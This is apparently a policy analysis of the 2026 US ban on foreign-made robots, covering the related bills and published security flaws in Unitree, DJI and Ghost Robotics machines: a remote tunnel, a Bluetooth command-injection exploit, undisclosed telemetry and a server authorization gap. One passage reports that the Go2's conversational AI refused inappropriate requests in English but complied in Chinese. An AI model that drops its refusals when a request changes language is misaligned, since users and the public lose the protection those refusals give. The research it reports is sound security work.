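The import proposal accompanied *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC's binding order on logic-bearing hardware from companies named on the Covered List. The agency adopted the order on 22 July, six days before it added robots to the list, and the order took effect on 13 October, according to Pillsbury.

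Such hardware includes any component that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. This covers practically every modern processor, but not a bracket or a gear. The FCC will refuse to authorize a new device that contains such a part if it would have refused the same device if the part's maker had made it.

The order changes nothing for a foreign-produced robot without a Conditional Approval, which the FCC must already refuse. It matters for robots that the ban does not stop, which are those built in the United States with enough American parts and those with a Conditional Approval. For example, a security robot built in Texas might pass the domestic production test but have a camera module with a Hikvision processor. Hikvision's entry covers video surveillance equipment for security purposes, so the FCC would probably have refused the robot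 if Hikvision had built it, and must therefore refuse the Texan one. A laundry-folding robot with a Huawei chip is a harder case, because Huawei's entry covers telecommunications equipment and a household robot may not count as that.

Components from unlisted Chinese companies do not trigger the order. An American robot maker may use Unitree's motor controllers because Unitree is not named on the Covered List, but their cost counts as foreign in the domestic production test.

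Almost immediately, in the week of Intel's waiver, the FCC used the new rule to bar two products from the US market because they contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. *Covered List Roundup* warns that manufacturers will find compliance difficult because no central list names every company whose parts are banned. The FCC publishes a list of affiliates and subsidiaries but describes it as incomplete. It has also proposed going further and refusing any device that contains a listed company's components or software.

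The order will also require online marketplaces to display each device's FCC ID, the number that identifies its authorization. If the marketplace stores or owns the product, it must check that the ID is valid and belongs to that product. If an outside seller ships the product, the marketplace must still check that the ID is valid but need not independently verify that it matches the product. A dishonest seller could therefore list a new, unauthorized robot dog under the ID of an older, authorized model. The sale would be illegal, but the marketplace might not catch it.

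### A timeline for two models from one maker

Suppose a company in South Korea builds two robot dogs there. The FCC authorized the first, A, in March 2026. Its successor, B, has stronger motors and a new processor.

| Date | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | Imports and sales continue, and the waiver allows software updates. | The FCC can no longer authorize it, even if finished units are already in a warehouse. |
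| 13 October 2026 | The component order applies to new authorizations, so A keeps the one it has. | B must also be free of the components that the order bars. |
| November 2026 | A supplier discontinues a memory chip. The company needs a hardware waiver to use a different one. | The company sends 20 units to a US laboratory for testing and applies for a Conditional Approval. |
| Spring 2027 | If the FCC refuses the waiver, production for the US market ends when the old chips run out. | If the Department of War approves B, the company can seek an ordinary authorization. If not, B stays off the US market. |
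| 1 January 2028 | Nothing changes. | By Taft's reading, the period for filing applications has ended. |
| 1 January 2029 | The update waiver may end. Without an extension or a new rule, security patches become unlawful. | If B has an approval that is still in force, its updates do not depend on the waiver. |

Approval would remove B from the Covered List, so the company could then change B's hardware through the ordinary procedure. A would still need a waiver for a new memory chip, so the company might benefit from including A in its application, even though A is already legal to sell.

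## Bills and other measures against Chinese robots

The FCC acknowledges that its ban does not affect what the federal government buys or uses. The ban therefore does not stop a federal laboratory from buying a new Chinese humanoid that no shop could legally sell to a private customer.

The gap exists because section 302 of the Communications Act exempts devices for use by the US government, so federal buyers never needed the authorization that the ban blocks.

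Ordinary purchasing law only partly keeps Chinese robots out of federal agencies. The Trade Agreements Act generally excludes Chinese goods from large federal contracts, but for small purchases the Buy American rules mostly give domestic products a price advantage. When comparing bids, a civilian agency typically adds 20% to the price of a foreign offer if the competing American bidder is a large company, and 30% if it is a small one. A $20,000 Chinese humanoid would therefore be treated as costing at most $26,000, still far less than a $90,000 American one.

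### The American Security Robotics Act

In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, introduced a bill to ban federal purchases of Chinese robots. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, sponsored it in the House. In Cotton's announcement of the bill, Schumer called the ban a starting point for protecting the country from Chinese robots.

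The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would ban executive agencies from buying covered robots as soon as it became law. A year later, it would also ban agencies from operating them, including through contractors, and ban anyone from buying or operating them with federal money received through a contract, grant or cooperative agreement.

Under the grant provision, a university robotics group could keep a Unitree robot dog it had bought with private money, but it could not use federal grant money to run it.

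The bill covers "unmanned ground vehicle systems", which it defines in almost the same words that the interagency body used four months later for advanced robotic devices. It sets no minimum weight and does not require a network connection, so it would include some small or offline machines that the FCC's rule leaves out. A robot is "covered" if the company that manufactured or assembled it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Secretary of War considers the company subject to those governments' influence or control, or if the company is a subsidiary or affiliate of either kind of company.

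Four departments could still use such robots: Homeland Security, War, State and Justice. The department's head would have to show that the purchase or use was in the national interest, and that it also met one of two conditions:

- Its sole purpose is certain research and testing, or work such as counterterrorism, protective missions and criminal investigations.
- The robot can no longer exchange data with a covered company, and the department's head has determined that it poses no cybersecurity risk to national security.

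The exemption is generous because the four departments are probably the most likely federal users of patrol robots, and the data condition would let them buy a Chinese robot and modify it before use. Agencies without the exemption, such as the Department of Agriculture, would face tighter limits than the Border Patrol.

An earlier bill, from November 2025, covered fewer kinds of machine (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would have barred agencies from buying humanoids from covered companies, and contractors from using them on federal work. Its definition required a humanoid to understand spoken or written commands, so it would not have covered a walking robot without that ability. But it did apply to robots that a covered company had only designed, tested or developed, whereas the 2026 bill would not cover a robot that a Chinese company designed but an unrelated Vietnamese company built.

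The Cotton–Schumer bill, S. 4235, was introduced on 26 March and had not advanced by the end of May, according to *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) on the bill tracker Congress.wiki. In June, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a very similar ban on purchases, though filing an amendment does not add it to the bill. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

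### Two proposals called the GUARD Act

Two House proposals share the name GUARD Act. One would use the FCC's Covered List to keep adversary-made robots out of the whole US market, and the other would restrict only the Department of War.

#### The Select Committee's bill

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act, H.R. 9129. He unveiled it on 3 June 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, is also a sponsor.

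The Select Committee on China describes a security review of humanoids and quadrupeds from adversary countries, followed by a place on the Covered List for those that pose an unacceptable risk. PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* gives the timetable:

1. National security agencies have one year to decide whether the products pose an unacceptable risk.
2. If they find one, the FCC must list the products within 30 days.
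3. If they miss the deadline, the FCC must list everything the bill covers.

Because of the last step, agencies cannot exempt Chinese robots by doing nothing. Congress had already taken this approach with drones. The defense act for fiscal 2025 gave agencies a year to review equipment from the Chinese makers DJI and Autel, with automatic listing if they failed to finish. The FCC listed foreign-produced drones the day before that deadline.

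The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers companies that have a joint venture, technology-sharing agreement or licensing agreement with certain adversary companies. A European manufacturer that builds robot dogs under license from Unitree could therefore have its own products reviewed.

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on the bill on 22 July, according to the Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots* (2026). Robbins (2026), testifying for the trade group AUVSI, supported the bill and argued that Chinese robots had already gained a foothold in American research institutions and police forces. He expected little disruption to commerce because China supplied only about 4% of US industrial robot imports, worth roughly $30 million in 2024. That figure is weak support because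 industrial robots are mostly factory arms, while the bill concerns humanoids and robot dogs. His estimate that one leading Chinese maker of both had worldwide revenue of about $250 million is more relevant.

Six days after the hearing, the FCC did most of what the bill was meant to do. It acted without a year of review and covered robots from every foreign country. Moolenaar welcomed the decision but still wanted the bill to pass. He argued in the Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026) for a law "that cannot be easily changed by future administrations".

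He has a point, because the FCC must remove the robot entry if the body that made the determination reverses it. The bill would only partly protect against that. It would force agencies to decide, and a later administration that wanted to admit Chinese robots would have to justify itself in a formal review, but the listing would still depend largely on what the agencies found. The bill's coverage of Chinese control software as a product in its own right is a clearer addition, because the FCC's entry is based only on where the hardware comes from.

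H.R. 9129 was still in committee in early September.

#### The ban in the House defense bill

The other GUARD Act, the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, is section 163 of H.R. 8800, according to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog. H.R. 8800 is the House version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill.

Section 163 would prohibit the Department of War from procuring humanoids produced by foreign adversaries. It excludes assistive medical devices and industrial robots permanently installed in controlled manufacturing environments. The section's heading on BillSponsor also mentions "use", and the South China Morning Post reported that the department could not lease or operate such robots either. A ban on operating them would affect humanoids already in service. The section does not cover robot dogs, which are cheaper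 and more common in military trials.

The House passed the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Stassis's *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote* (2026). The bill also contained part of Moolenaar's bill, which is one reason the two GUARD Acts are easy to confuse. The Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) describes this part as requiring the department to begin determining whether the country should ban Chinese robots nationwide. The South China Morning Post noted that the defense bill left out Moolenaar's most sweeping measures.

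The Senate did not get as far with its own version. A vote to move toward debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released a final text reflecting an agreement between the two chambers. In the House bill, the humanoid ban was Section 163, in the title on procurement, directly after a section on buying F-35 aircraft. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no longer has the ban there. After the F-35 section, the title has only sections on F-35 technical data and small drones. The next title, on research and testing, has no section on humanoids either.

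The ban is absent from the procurement title, but negotiators may have either dropped it or moved it to a later title, such as the one on acquisition policy, where Congress often puts purchasing restrictions. The final text was also not yet law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the 4,110-page bill on 9 December, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961.

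### Unitree's designation as a Chinese military company

The Department of War can already restrict its own purchases from particular companies, and it has put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. The list, kept under section 1260H of the defense act for fiscal 2021, covers companies operating in the United States that the department links to China's armed forces. A company can be linked through ownership or control, or because it contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. Being listed does not mean that the department has found a security flaw in a company's robots.

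The designation's main legal effect comes from the defense act for fiscal 2024. Since 30 June 2026, the act has barred the Department of War from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, the department may not buy their finished products through a dealer either. Components are exempt, so an American robot with Unitree motors would remain eligible. The designation does not block imports or stop private buyers or other federal departments from dealing with Unitree.

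Cleary Trade Watch expects section 163 to have a limited practical effect because the department already faces procurement restrictions. That is largely right for Unitree, but a ban on all adversary-made humanoids would do more against manufacturers the department has not listed, because the department would not have to investigate each company first. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June proposed another approach, an annual review of Chinese companies selling robots in the United States to decide which belonged on the military-company list.

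### The Commerce Department's tariff inquiry

The Department of Commerce opened an inquiry into imports of robotics and industrial machinery on 2 September 2025, almost eleven months before the FCC's ban. It acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The law gives the department 270 days to report, which put the deadline at the end of May 2026. If the report finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to restrict imports, usually with a tariff.

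The inquiry concerns factory equipment at least as much as humanoids, and it is not specific to China. It could cover the fixed industrial arms that the FCC's rule excludes. A tariff would also apply to foreign robots that the FCC authorized before 28 July, making them more expensive but not banning them. But a duty on parts could push some American-built robots below the domestic-content threshold.

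### How the measures compare

| Measure | Whom it binds | Countries | Robots | Must existing machines go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ban | Importers and sellers, except for federal use | All foreign countries | Most networked ground robots over 4.4 lb | No |
| American Security Robotics Act | Executive agencies and users of federal funds | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Ground robots of any weight | Yes, from federal use after one year, with exemptions |
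| Moolenaar's GUARD Act | Importers and sellers | Foreign adversaries | Humanoids, quadrupeds and their control software | No |
| Section 163 of the House defense bill | Department of War | Foreign adversaries | Humanoids | Yes, if the ban on use applies to them |
| Unitree's designation | Department of War | China | Unitree's finished products | No |
| Tariff inquiry | Importers, if a tariff follows | Potentially all | Robots and industrial machinery | No |

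### Naming adversaries or naming a place of production

Whether the bills cover a robot depends on who made it, whereas coverage under the FCC's rule depends on where the maker built it and what its parts cost. The same robot can therefore be covered under one test but not the other.

If Unitree opened a factory in Texas and bought 80% of its components, by cost, from American suppliers, the FCC's rule would treat the robots made there as domestic. The American Security Robotics Act would still stop federal agencies from buying them, because a Chinese company's subsidiary would own the factory. By contrast, a humanoid that a German company builds in Munich needs a Conditional Approval to enter the US market, but the Senate bill would let an agency buy it as long as the company had no disqualifying ties to China or another covered country.

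Unlike the FCC's rule, the Senate bill has no component test. An agency could therefore buy a humanoid that an American company assembles with Chinese motors and a Chinese battery, even if those parts cost enough to make the robot foreign-produced under the FCC's rule.

A rule against named adversaries addresses the fear that Beijing could order a company under its control to spy on customers or disable their machines. It spares allies, but officials have to trace ownership and influence, and a company can hide behind a new brand or an intermediary. A rule based on where robots are made is harder to evade this way and pushes manufacturers to move factories and suppliers to the United States.

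Robbins had asked Congress to write protections for allies into law and to restrict finished robots from adversaries first, leaving components for further study, but the FCC's rule did neither.

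## What security tests and incidents found in the robots

The government's case against foreign robots rests partly on three security incidents cited in the National Security Determination. K&L Gates summarizes them as a possible pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs, reported in April 2025; an exploit from September 2025 that could spread from one robot to the next; and a vulnerability from early 2026 that exposed thousands of home robots. According to The Decoder, the determination calls the danger in the September case a "humanoid botnet", a network of robots under an attacker's control.

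Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* links two of the incidents to the Unitree Go1, a robot dog, and to UniPwn, a Bluetooth exploit that works on several Unitree models. The home robots were almost certainly DJI Romo vacuums, because the date, number of machines and kinds of data all match.

Two security researchers found the Unitree problems, and a hobbyist found DJI's. The FCC named no confirmed attack campaign against robots in use (Paganini, 2026, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

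Reports about such problems often combine three separate claims: that a robot's security is poor enough for a stranger to break into it, that it sends data to its maker without the owner's knowledge, and, most seriously, that somebody built in access for a government. Poor security does not prove government access, since careless engineers can work in any country and a spy agency would presumably prefer a way in that hobbyists could not find.

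### The hidden tunnel in the Unitree Go1

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre analyzed the software of the Go1, which Unitree sold in three versions for between $2,500 and $8,500. According to CyberInsider, all three versions contained a program that connects to CloudSail, a Chinese company's commercial remote-access service. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the program starts when the robot boots and becomes active once it detects an internet connection.

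CloudSail creates a tunnel, a direct link between two devices that bypasses a router's usual block on incoming connections. It is mainly used to control industrial equipment that is hard to reach. In the Go1, the tunnel gave complete remote control to anyone with a valid API key, a kind of password for software, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). It also gave access to the robot's network. Wireless Estimator reports that Go1s with the tunnel were running on networks at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Unitree had not mentioned the tunnel in the robot's documentation or let owners opt out of it.

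Accounts differ on how much access an attacker needed. AHA! assumes the attacker has a valid key and tentatively rates the severity at 6.1 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls the vulnerability critical. It reports that anyone who found a public web interface could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch live video from those online. They could also take full control of a robot if its owner had never changed the default password. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same system.

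According to the advisory's timeline, Makris and Finisterre told Unitree of their suspicion in a Twitter message in December 2023. They published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day, so Unitree had no private warning of the confirmed problem. Unitree revoked the key on 23 March without announcing it. AHA! issued its advisory on 27 March. The determination's date of April probably comes from press coverage, such as the Axios report of 1 April.

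Revoking the key closed the known route, but the tunnel program stayed on the robots. AHA! warns that the program would work again if the manufacturer issued another key. It advises owners to disable the program themselves, which requires some skill with the robot's onboard computer.

### UniPwn and later tests of Unitree robots

The same two researchers published the UniPwn exploit on 20 September 2025. It affects Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids, according to *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025). IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1 humanoid as affected.

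The flaw is in the Bluetooth connection through which an owner gives the robot its Wi-Fi settings. Unitree had protected that connection with the same encryption key in every robot, and the software did not check the settings it received before acting on them. An attacker could therefore disguise commands as Wi-Fi settings, a technique called command injection, and gain root access, which means unrestricted control of the robot's computer. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, which Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* estimates at about 30 meters, but did not need to touch the robot or know its owner's password.

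One flaw affected so many models because they share software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalog of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces all of Unitree's firmware to a single codebase with two main branches, one for the G1 and one for the Go2. It rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3.

Because the attack is wireless and gives full control, an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them too, forming a botnet. This is a sound technical inference, but nobody has reported a self-spreading attack. Makris and Finisterre did not release one, and the demonstration they published only made a robot reboot. Such an attack would spread quickly in a laboratory with a dozen robot dogs and hardly at all between homes that are far apart.

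Makris's more immediate worry was that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2. He told IEEE Spectrum that they had ignored his attempts to warn them before publication.

#### Unitree's response

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about the flaw in May 2025. Makris posted the shared keys publicly in July, the month the company stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the exploit came out, Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send out updates soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) described most of the problems as fixed, although owners were still waiting for the update. Taibo's *Yushu Technology responds to robot security vulnerabilities* (2025) adds that Unitree promised to keep improving "permission management", which presumably means control over who may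 access a robot.

It is unclear whether the update fixed the vulnerability on every model. In September 2026, a year after the statement, Humanoid Guide still described the G1's security questions as unresolved and the Bluetooth exploits as the central concern. The article is weak evidence because it relies on another outlet's report and repeats that report's mistaken claim that the FCC had put Unitree itself on the Covered List.

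#### An independent check on the Go2

Researchers at Shandong University and the City University of Hong Kong have confirmed part of UniPwn. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report ten weaknesses in the Go2, its phone app and its cloud service. One is a fixed encryption key in the app, identical to the key that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report for UniPwn. Another is that the robot's check on who is connecting is the same for every unit and every session. The team did not report testing the command injection that gives root access, so their work confirms only how an attacker gets past the encryption.

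Most of the other weaknesses depend on how close an attacker can get:

- From within Bluetooth range, someone could learn the owner's Wi-Fi password. They could also register a new or reset robot to their own account before the owner did.
- From the same Wi-Fi network, someone could log in to the robot's computer with a factory password that Unitree did not make owners change.
- Through a malicious app on the owner's phone, someone could send the robot false movement commands.
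- With a USB cable, someone could copy the robot's entire software or replace it with an altered version.

The team also tested the robot's conversational AI, which refused inappropriate requests in English but complied with equivalent ones in Chinese. They warn that this could lead to unsafe movement in a robot whose speech and motion are closely linked, but their example shows only offensive talk.

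Huang and colleagues treat all ten weaknesses as bad engineering. Their study is useful partly because they work in China and have no obvious reason to support an American case against a Chinese manufacturer. They tested only one model, which is not enough to support their claim that the weaknesses reflect problems across the whole industry.

#### The firmware flaw of February 2026

A newer flaw lets attackers tamper with Unitree's encrypted updates. They can obtain the material needed to decrypt an update, alter it and have a robot accept it as genuine. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that the flaw appears to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026.

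The update flaw is less urgent than UniPwn because, when the entry came out, no method of planting an altered update without the owner's knowledge had been publicly documented. Owners who install software from unofficial sources would be at more risk. But the flaw makes it harder to rely on patches to fix the other problems, since a robot that cannot distinguish genuine updates from altered ones might install an altered one instead.

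### What a Unitree G1 sent to outside servers

The robot security company Alias Robotics instead checked whether a humanoid that nobody had attacked was sending out data. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, its founder, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), took apart a G1 that the company owned, studied its software and monitored its network traffic. In the central test, a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, he captured messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them, so he could read them.

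Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two outside servers, and it reconnected by itself after any interruption. Its settings called for a status report every 300 seconds. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and contained:

- the voltage, temperature and charge of the battery
- the robot's orientation and the position and temperature of its joints
- a list of the programs running
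- the load on its processor and memory

Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent, no notice that the robot was sending data and no setting to stop the transmission. This is good evidence that the robot sent data without disclosing it, but it covers only one robot on one day. Most of the data would be useful for maintenance, although it also shows when somebody is using the robot and roughly what the robot is doing.

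#### The claim about sound and video

The recorded messages do not show that the G1 sent audio or visual data to the servers, although the study's abstract lists both among the information sent. Mayoral-Vilches did find that the robot had the means to send them. Its microphones recorded continuously, its camera fed video to other programs on the robot, and its software included a component for streaming video to a cloud service. In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm surveillance through these channels from their "limited telemetry inspection."

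The amount of data in the recording also argues against it. Mayoral-Vilches gives the speed of the main connection as about 1.03 megabits per second, enough for a modest video stream. But he also reports that the robot sent that server 187,378 bytes in the ten minutes:

187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

The robot sent an average of about 2,500 bits per second, roughly 400 times slower than the speed he gives. At 1.03 megabits per second, it would have sent about 77 megabytes. His figure may describe a brief burst, but it cannot be the average. The actual average is far too slow for video and below the rate of an ordinary voice call.

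Some of the traffic is unexplained. Two or three status reports would total about 14 kilobytes, so the robot either reported more often than its settings specify or also sent other data. The byte counts exclude the voice assistant's separate connection to a third server. A voice assistant that relies on a cloud service would normally send it some record of what people ask, so speech could have left the robot through that connection.

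Mayoral-Vilches describes the servers as Chinese, but the robot's settings list two reporting addresses under Unitree's domain, one for China and a default labeled "global". A robot outside China may therefore report to a server that is also outside China, though Unitree would still control that server. In its September 2025 statement, Unitree mentioned "network-related issues", which may or may not include the robot's reports to these servers.

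Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the test on another G1. Recording and accounting for every message over several days would answer most of these questions.

#### How far to trust the conclusions

Mayoral-Vilches grades the G1's security B+, praises Unitree's engineering and considers the robot's protections probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. He also compares deploying a G1 to installing a foreign intelligence platform, which is hard to reconcile with that praise. The praise is also open to question because the shorter paper describes a hard-coded key shared by the whole fleet, then reprints a table comparing the G1 with the industry that credits it with having no hard-coded secrets.

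He also interprets some features as deliberate obstacles to owners who want to stop the reports. One is a supervising program that restarts the reporting service if someone shuts it down. But the same program supervises the services for walking and balance, where an automatic restart is a sensible precaution. The encrypted settings, which keep an owner from changing the server address, support his view better.

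In the second half of the study, Mayoral-Vilches installed Alias's own AI hacking software on the G1 and had it look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. It found a private key that any program on the robot could read. A server refused an anonymous login, and the team did not try to log in with the robot's credentials, for ethical reasons. The test shows that a hijacked humanoid could serve as a base for attacks, as most networked computers could. Alias has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that humanoids need this kind of AI to defend them.

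### The exposure of about 7,000 robot vacuums

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and wrote his own app. When the app connected, thousands of other people's vacuums also responded, according to the original report, The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

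He could steer the machines, watch and listen through them, and see floor plans of the homes they cleaned. TechRadar adds that he could see the robots' internet addresses, which indicate roughly where they are. Fortune (2026) reports that he could have accessed nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries, while Tom's Hardware gives about 6,700. He told The Verge that he had tested the live video and sound with a friend.

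Azdoufal had used his own vacuum's access token, a digital credential that identifies a device or user, and had not broken any password or encryption. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's message server checked whether a user had logged in but not which robots that user was entitled to see. Because the flaw was in the server rather than the vacuum, an attacker could have exploited it from anywhere in the world, which made it more dangerous than UniPwn in that respect. It was also easier to repair, because DJI could change its own server without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update.

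According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, Azdoufal did not exploit the access and took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. TechRadar reported that DJI was patching the vulnerabilities. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), says that DJI issued a fix.

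In one passage K&L Gates describes the robots as "operating inside American homes", but its summary of the determination refers to homes worldwide, and press reports place the robots in 24 countries. The case is strong evidence of poor security at DJI, though none of the reports suggests that the company left the server open on purpose.

### Tests of robots from other countries

The closest comparison is the Vision 60, a robot dog from the US company Ghost Robotics. It has also had serious flaws, and INCIBE has published two sets of them.

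INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes one critical flaw and two of high severity. The robot, which can be operated over Wi-Fi or a cellular network, communicated with its controller without encryption or identity checks, so an attacker could impersonate the controller and take over. Its physical ports were also open to anyone who plugged in a device, and the app contained login details that gave full control of the robot.

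The second set of flaws appeared on 27 July 2026, the day the interagency body sent its determination to the FCC. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists three more high-severity flaws, in a later version of the app. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, move it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker could also cut off the legitimate operator and keep them from regaining control. Neither advisory reports a fix.

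These flaws are about as bad as Unitree's. Having no identity check is arguably a more basic mistake than using one key for every robot. The severity scores cannot be used to rank the two companies, because INCIBE rated the Vision 60 under a newer version of the scoring system than the one used for UniPwn and the Go1.

Robots from other makers may be more secure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compared six commercial platforms, including Spot, the robot dog from Boston Dynamics, and ANYmal, a Swiss robot dog for industrial inspection. It found that each Spot has its own cryptographic key, so a key extracted from one would not work on another. The Unitree robots lacked this protection. But Sabouri relied on public documents and known vulnerabilities and did not test the robots.

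Direct security tests are rare for any legged robot. Sabouri reviewed 130 publications and found only "a handful" of experimental studies that apply directly to quadrupeds, including UniPwn and the first set of Ghost Robotics flaws. There appear to be no published tests of comparable depth on humanoids from Tesla, Figure or Agility Robotics, or on any South Korean model.

Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, and Huang and colleagues chose the Go2 for similar reasons. A university can buy a robot dog for a few thousand dollars and take it apart, but it cannot easily get a humanoid that the maker supplies only to selected customers. The number of known flaws in Unitree's robots therefore partly reflects how many people have looked for them.

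The tests show that Unitree sold robots with serious, avoidable weaknesses, but they cannot establish that Chinese robots are less secure than others. The Vision 60 clearly shows that American manufacture does not prevent such mistakes.

### The difference between a flaw and a backdoor

A flaw is a mistake, while a backdoor is a hidden way in that somebody installed on purpose. An attacker can exploit both in the same way, and a skilled programmer can make a backdoor look like a mistake, so examining the code often does not settle which one it is. The cases differ in what they support:

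| Robot | What an attacker needed | Status of the fix | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | A valid key, by AHA!'s account | Key revoked, but tunnel program still on the robots | Poor security and an undisclosed connection |
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (UniPwn) | Bluetooth range | Update promised in September 2025, outcome unclear | Poor security |
| Unitree Go2 (ten weaknesses) | Anything from Bluetooth range to a USB cable | Unclear | Poor security |
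| Unitree G1 (status reports) | Nothing, since the robot sent the data itself | Unclear | Undisclosed transmission of machine data |
| DJI Romo | The token of any Romo | Fixed, according to OECD | Poor security |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Access to the robot's network, radio link or ports | None reported | Poor security |

The Go1 comes closest to having a deliberate backdoor. Somebody had to put the tunnel program on the robot and set it to start automatically, so AHA! classifies it as "hidden functionality" rather than a programming error. The access was intentional in that sense, but its purpose is unclear. Unitree's engineers may have wanted to help customers remotely, or they may have used the tunnel during development and never removed it. According to ZME Science, Makris and Finisterre's report takes no position on whether the tunnel was intentional or just bad design.

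The details fit an innocent explanation somewhat better. The tunnel used a commercial product under its own name, and outside researchers obtained a working key. An intelligence service would probably have taken more care. Even if nobody meant any harm, Unitree's delay is hard to excuse, because it knew of the suspicion from December 2023 and revoked the key only after the findings became public more than 15 months later.

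Makris also asked whether Unitree was introducing vulnerabilities like UniPwn on purpose or through sloppy development, and told IEEE Spectrum that "both answers are equally bad". That is true for the robots' owners, but governments need a different remedy for each. A careless company can improve if customers or regulators insist on security tests and prompt patches. If a company built in hidden access for a government, patches wouldn't solve the problem, because the company could use a later one to restore the access.

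No evidence that would establish the more serious charge, such as server logs of an intelligence agency using the tunnel or an instruction to Unitree to install it, has become public for any of these robots. The G1's status reports do give a Chinese company data that the Chinese authorities could ask for, but Mayoral-Vilches recorded only the robot's side of the exchange and could not see what happened to the data afterwards.

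## The national security argument and the objections to it

The government's case for the ban is based on what foreign robots make possible, so it does not depend on proof that anyone built a backdoor for Beijing. In its July notice, the FCC (2026) quotes the interagency body's two formal findings. One is that foreign-produced robots create a weakness in the supply chain that could harm the country's economy and its national security. The other is that they create a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure, and therefore to the safety of Americans.

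Neither finding names a country. When reporters asked about the assessments behind them, an FCC official speaking anonymously pointed to the published determinations, according to Nextgov. The agencies may have classified evidence, but outsiders can judge only the public argument. With the additions that supporters make, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A networked mobile robot collects sensitive data and can act physically, so whoever controls its software can use it to spy or do damage.
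2. American buyers cannot see how a foreign manufacturer develops its robots or what it will put in later updates.
3. A foreign government can make a manufacturer misuse its access, and Chinese law helps Beijing do so.
4. If Americans come to depend on foreign robots, a foreign government can also harm them by cutting off the supply.
5. No milder measure would reduce these risks enough.

Supporters conclude that the United States should keep out new foreign-produced models unless the Department of War clears them. This conclusion depends on the last premise, which supporters rarely state.

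### What control of a robot would allow

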